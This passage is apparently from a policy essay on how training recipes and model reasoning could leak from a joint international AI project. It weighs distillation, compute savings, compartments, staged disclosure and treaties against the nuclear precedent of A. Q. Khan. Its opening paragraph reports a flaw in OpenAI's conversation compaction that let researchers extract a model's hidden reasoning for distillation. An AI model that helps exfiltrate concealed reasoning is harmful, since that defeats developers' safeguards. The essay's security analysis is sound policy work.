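Developers can make a model's answers less useful to rivals by hiding its reasoning, the text it writes before replying, because a rival learns more from the reasoning than from the conclusion. This protection can also fail. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. OpenAI has since fixed it, according to thezvi.

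Accusations of distillation are hard to settle. A laboratory whose model resembles a competitor's can reply that both learned from the same websites, many of which now carry text written by AI. A member of a joint project could simply reply that it was entitled to the shared model's answers.

Distillation mainly helps a rival that is content to stay behind the leading developers. The rival needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from, chips to train it, and a better model to query. Distillation does not teach the rival how to surpass that better model, so the recipe is still worth stealing.

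### How much computing a recipe saves

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how quickly the computing needed to reach a given ability falls. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that it falls by a factor of about 3 a year, so a model that takes 90 units of computing this year would take 30 next year. Another estimate is a factor of about 6, with a wide margin of error. For developers catching up to an ability somebody has already reached, estimates range from 16 to 60 a year. These followers know the goal is possible, can read what others have published and can distil existing models, so they can make much of this faster progress without stealing a recipe.

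A rival with 100,000 chips and the current recipe could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months, as in the earlier example. The table shows what it would need to reach the same ability with a recipe that is one year old.

| Yearly progress | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 14 months | 300,000 |
| 6 times | 2 years 5 months | 600,000 |
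| 16 times | 6 years | 1.6 million |
| 60 times | 24 years | 6 million |

At the lowest rate, a stolen recipe would save the rival two thirds of the computing, or the work of 200,000 extra chips for five months. This equals about 83,000 chips running for a year. Balancing data centres across countries would not account for this saving.

The times in the lower rows are too long, because the rival's researchers would keep improving its methods. If they could find the missing methods in a year, the rival could wait until then and train for five months, finishing after 17 months. The theft would therefore save nine or ten months at the lowest rate and about a year at the others. A stolen recipe cannot save much more time than the thief's research was behind, unless the thief lacks the people or the chips to do its own research.

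A year at most is close to the 1946 board's guess about atomic secrets. But a country that knew all the theory of the bomb still faced years of building, while a government that already had 100,000 chips would need only the five months.

### Why a stolen recipe may travel slowly

Recipes may well leak less than these figures imply. Written instructions leave out much of what experienced people know, such as which warning signs matter during a training run. A laboratory's code also depends on its own chips, data and software. Ding's business plan, according to ABC News, was to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, which would have meant rebuilding a great deal around the stolen files.

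Pakistan also needed more than Khan's drawings. In 1976 a Dutch company supplied it with 6,200 hard steel tubes for centrifuge casings, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. An official told the embassy that the company kept exporting after the government warned it to stop. Its manager insisted that such tubes were common and anyone could order them. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, more than twenty years after Khan left the Netherlands, though it could probably have built one well before then.

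Pakistan might also have succeeded without him. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the American nuclear programme. The study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. On that view, the theft saved Pakistan time.

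The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring. Pakistan had to manufacture thousands of precise machines, whereas a laboratory with suitable chips can run stolen code the same day. Tacit skill can also move with the people who have it. Khan took his own experience to Pakistan along with the designs, and a company that recruits a rival's engineers gains their experience too. I expect that documents alone would help a weak laboratory slowly, and that documents together with two or three of the people who wrote them would help a strong one within months.

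### What the members could do about it

The members could disclose the recipe to everyone on a schedule, as the board proposed for atomic knowledge. An AI project could first share its methods for testing models, then those for running them, and release each training recipe after a fixed delay. If better recipes cut the computing needed to a third each year, a member that receives them a year late needs three times the contractor's computing to match its models, and a member that receives them two years late needs nine times as much.

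Disclosing training recipes would reduce suspicion. The board thought that "the very fact of secrecy" would cause constant fear and friction among nations with separate programmes. But disclosure would also give every member the know-how for a rival programme. The project would then need to control chips as firmly as the board wanted uranium controlled, and many chips already belong to companies and governments outside the project.

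Compartments reduce the risk of a leak by letting each person know only part of the recipe. Suppose 1,000 people know the whole recipe, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on in a given year. The chance that it leaks that year is about 63 per cent. If the project divided the same staff into five groups, each knowing a different fifth, a thief would need a leak from all five, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 5,000. In practice, someone has to fit the parts together. If just 20 people know the whole recipe, the risk rises to about 2 per cent, nearly all of it from them.

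Compartments therefore work best if very few people see the whole recipe. But they slow research, since the person choosing the data may need to know what the model's designer has just discovered. Compartments also require enforcement. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had fired three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and the researchers responded with a public letter, according to The Straits Times. Enforcement could be harder in a joint project, where a dismissed researcher's government might sit on the board.

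The project could avoid some of this by having a single contractor develop the models with its existing staff and systems and give the members only the results. One company is simpler to guard than laboratories in nine countries, but the recipe stays in the contractor's country. If the project broke up, the other members might still hold copies of the last model, while that country could train the next one. Its government could order the company to stop working with foreigners, without having to seize a building.

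One compromise, modeled on ETC, is a technology company that several countries own and oversee together. ETC's governments supervise its secrets through a committee that excludes shareholders. This arrangement would stop any one government from legally claiming the training recipe for itself, but staff could still take the recipe home with them, and the country where most of them lived would still have an advantage.

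Finally, the members could agree by treaty to limit research on more efficient training outside the project. A country limited to 10,000 chips would need at least about four years to train a Grok 4-scale model. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the country could train an equally capable model on the same chips in a little over five months. A treaty that limited chips but not research would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

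Research is much harder to police than chips. A new method can start as an idea and a small experiment, and many of the methods a treaty would restrict also make harmless AI cheaper. Limits on research might also drive away the people who know most. A researcher whose work became illegal at home could move to a country outside the treaty, taking tacit skill that a stolen document lacks. Members could pay researchers to stay or give them posts inside the project, but a government could keep all of them only by restricting their right to leave. Once they had left, it could do little about them, as Dutch prosecutors could do little about Khan.
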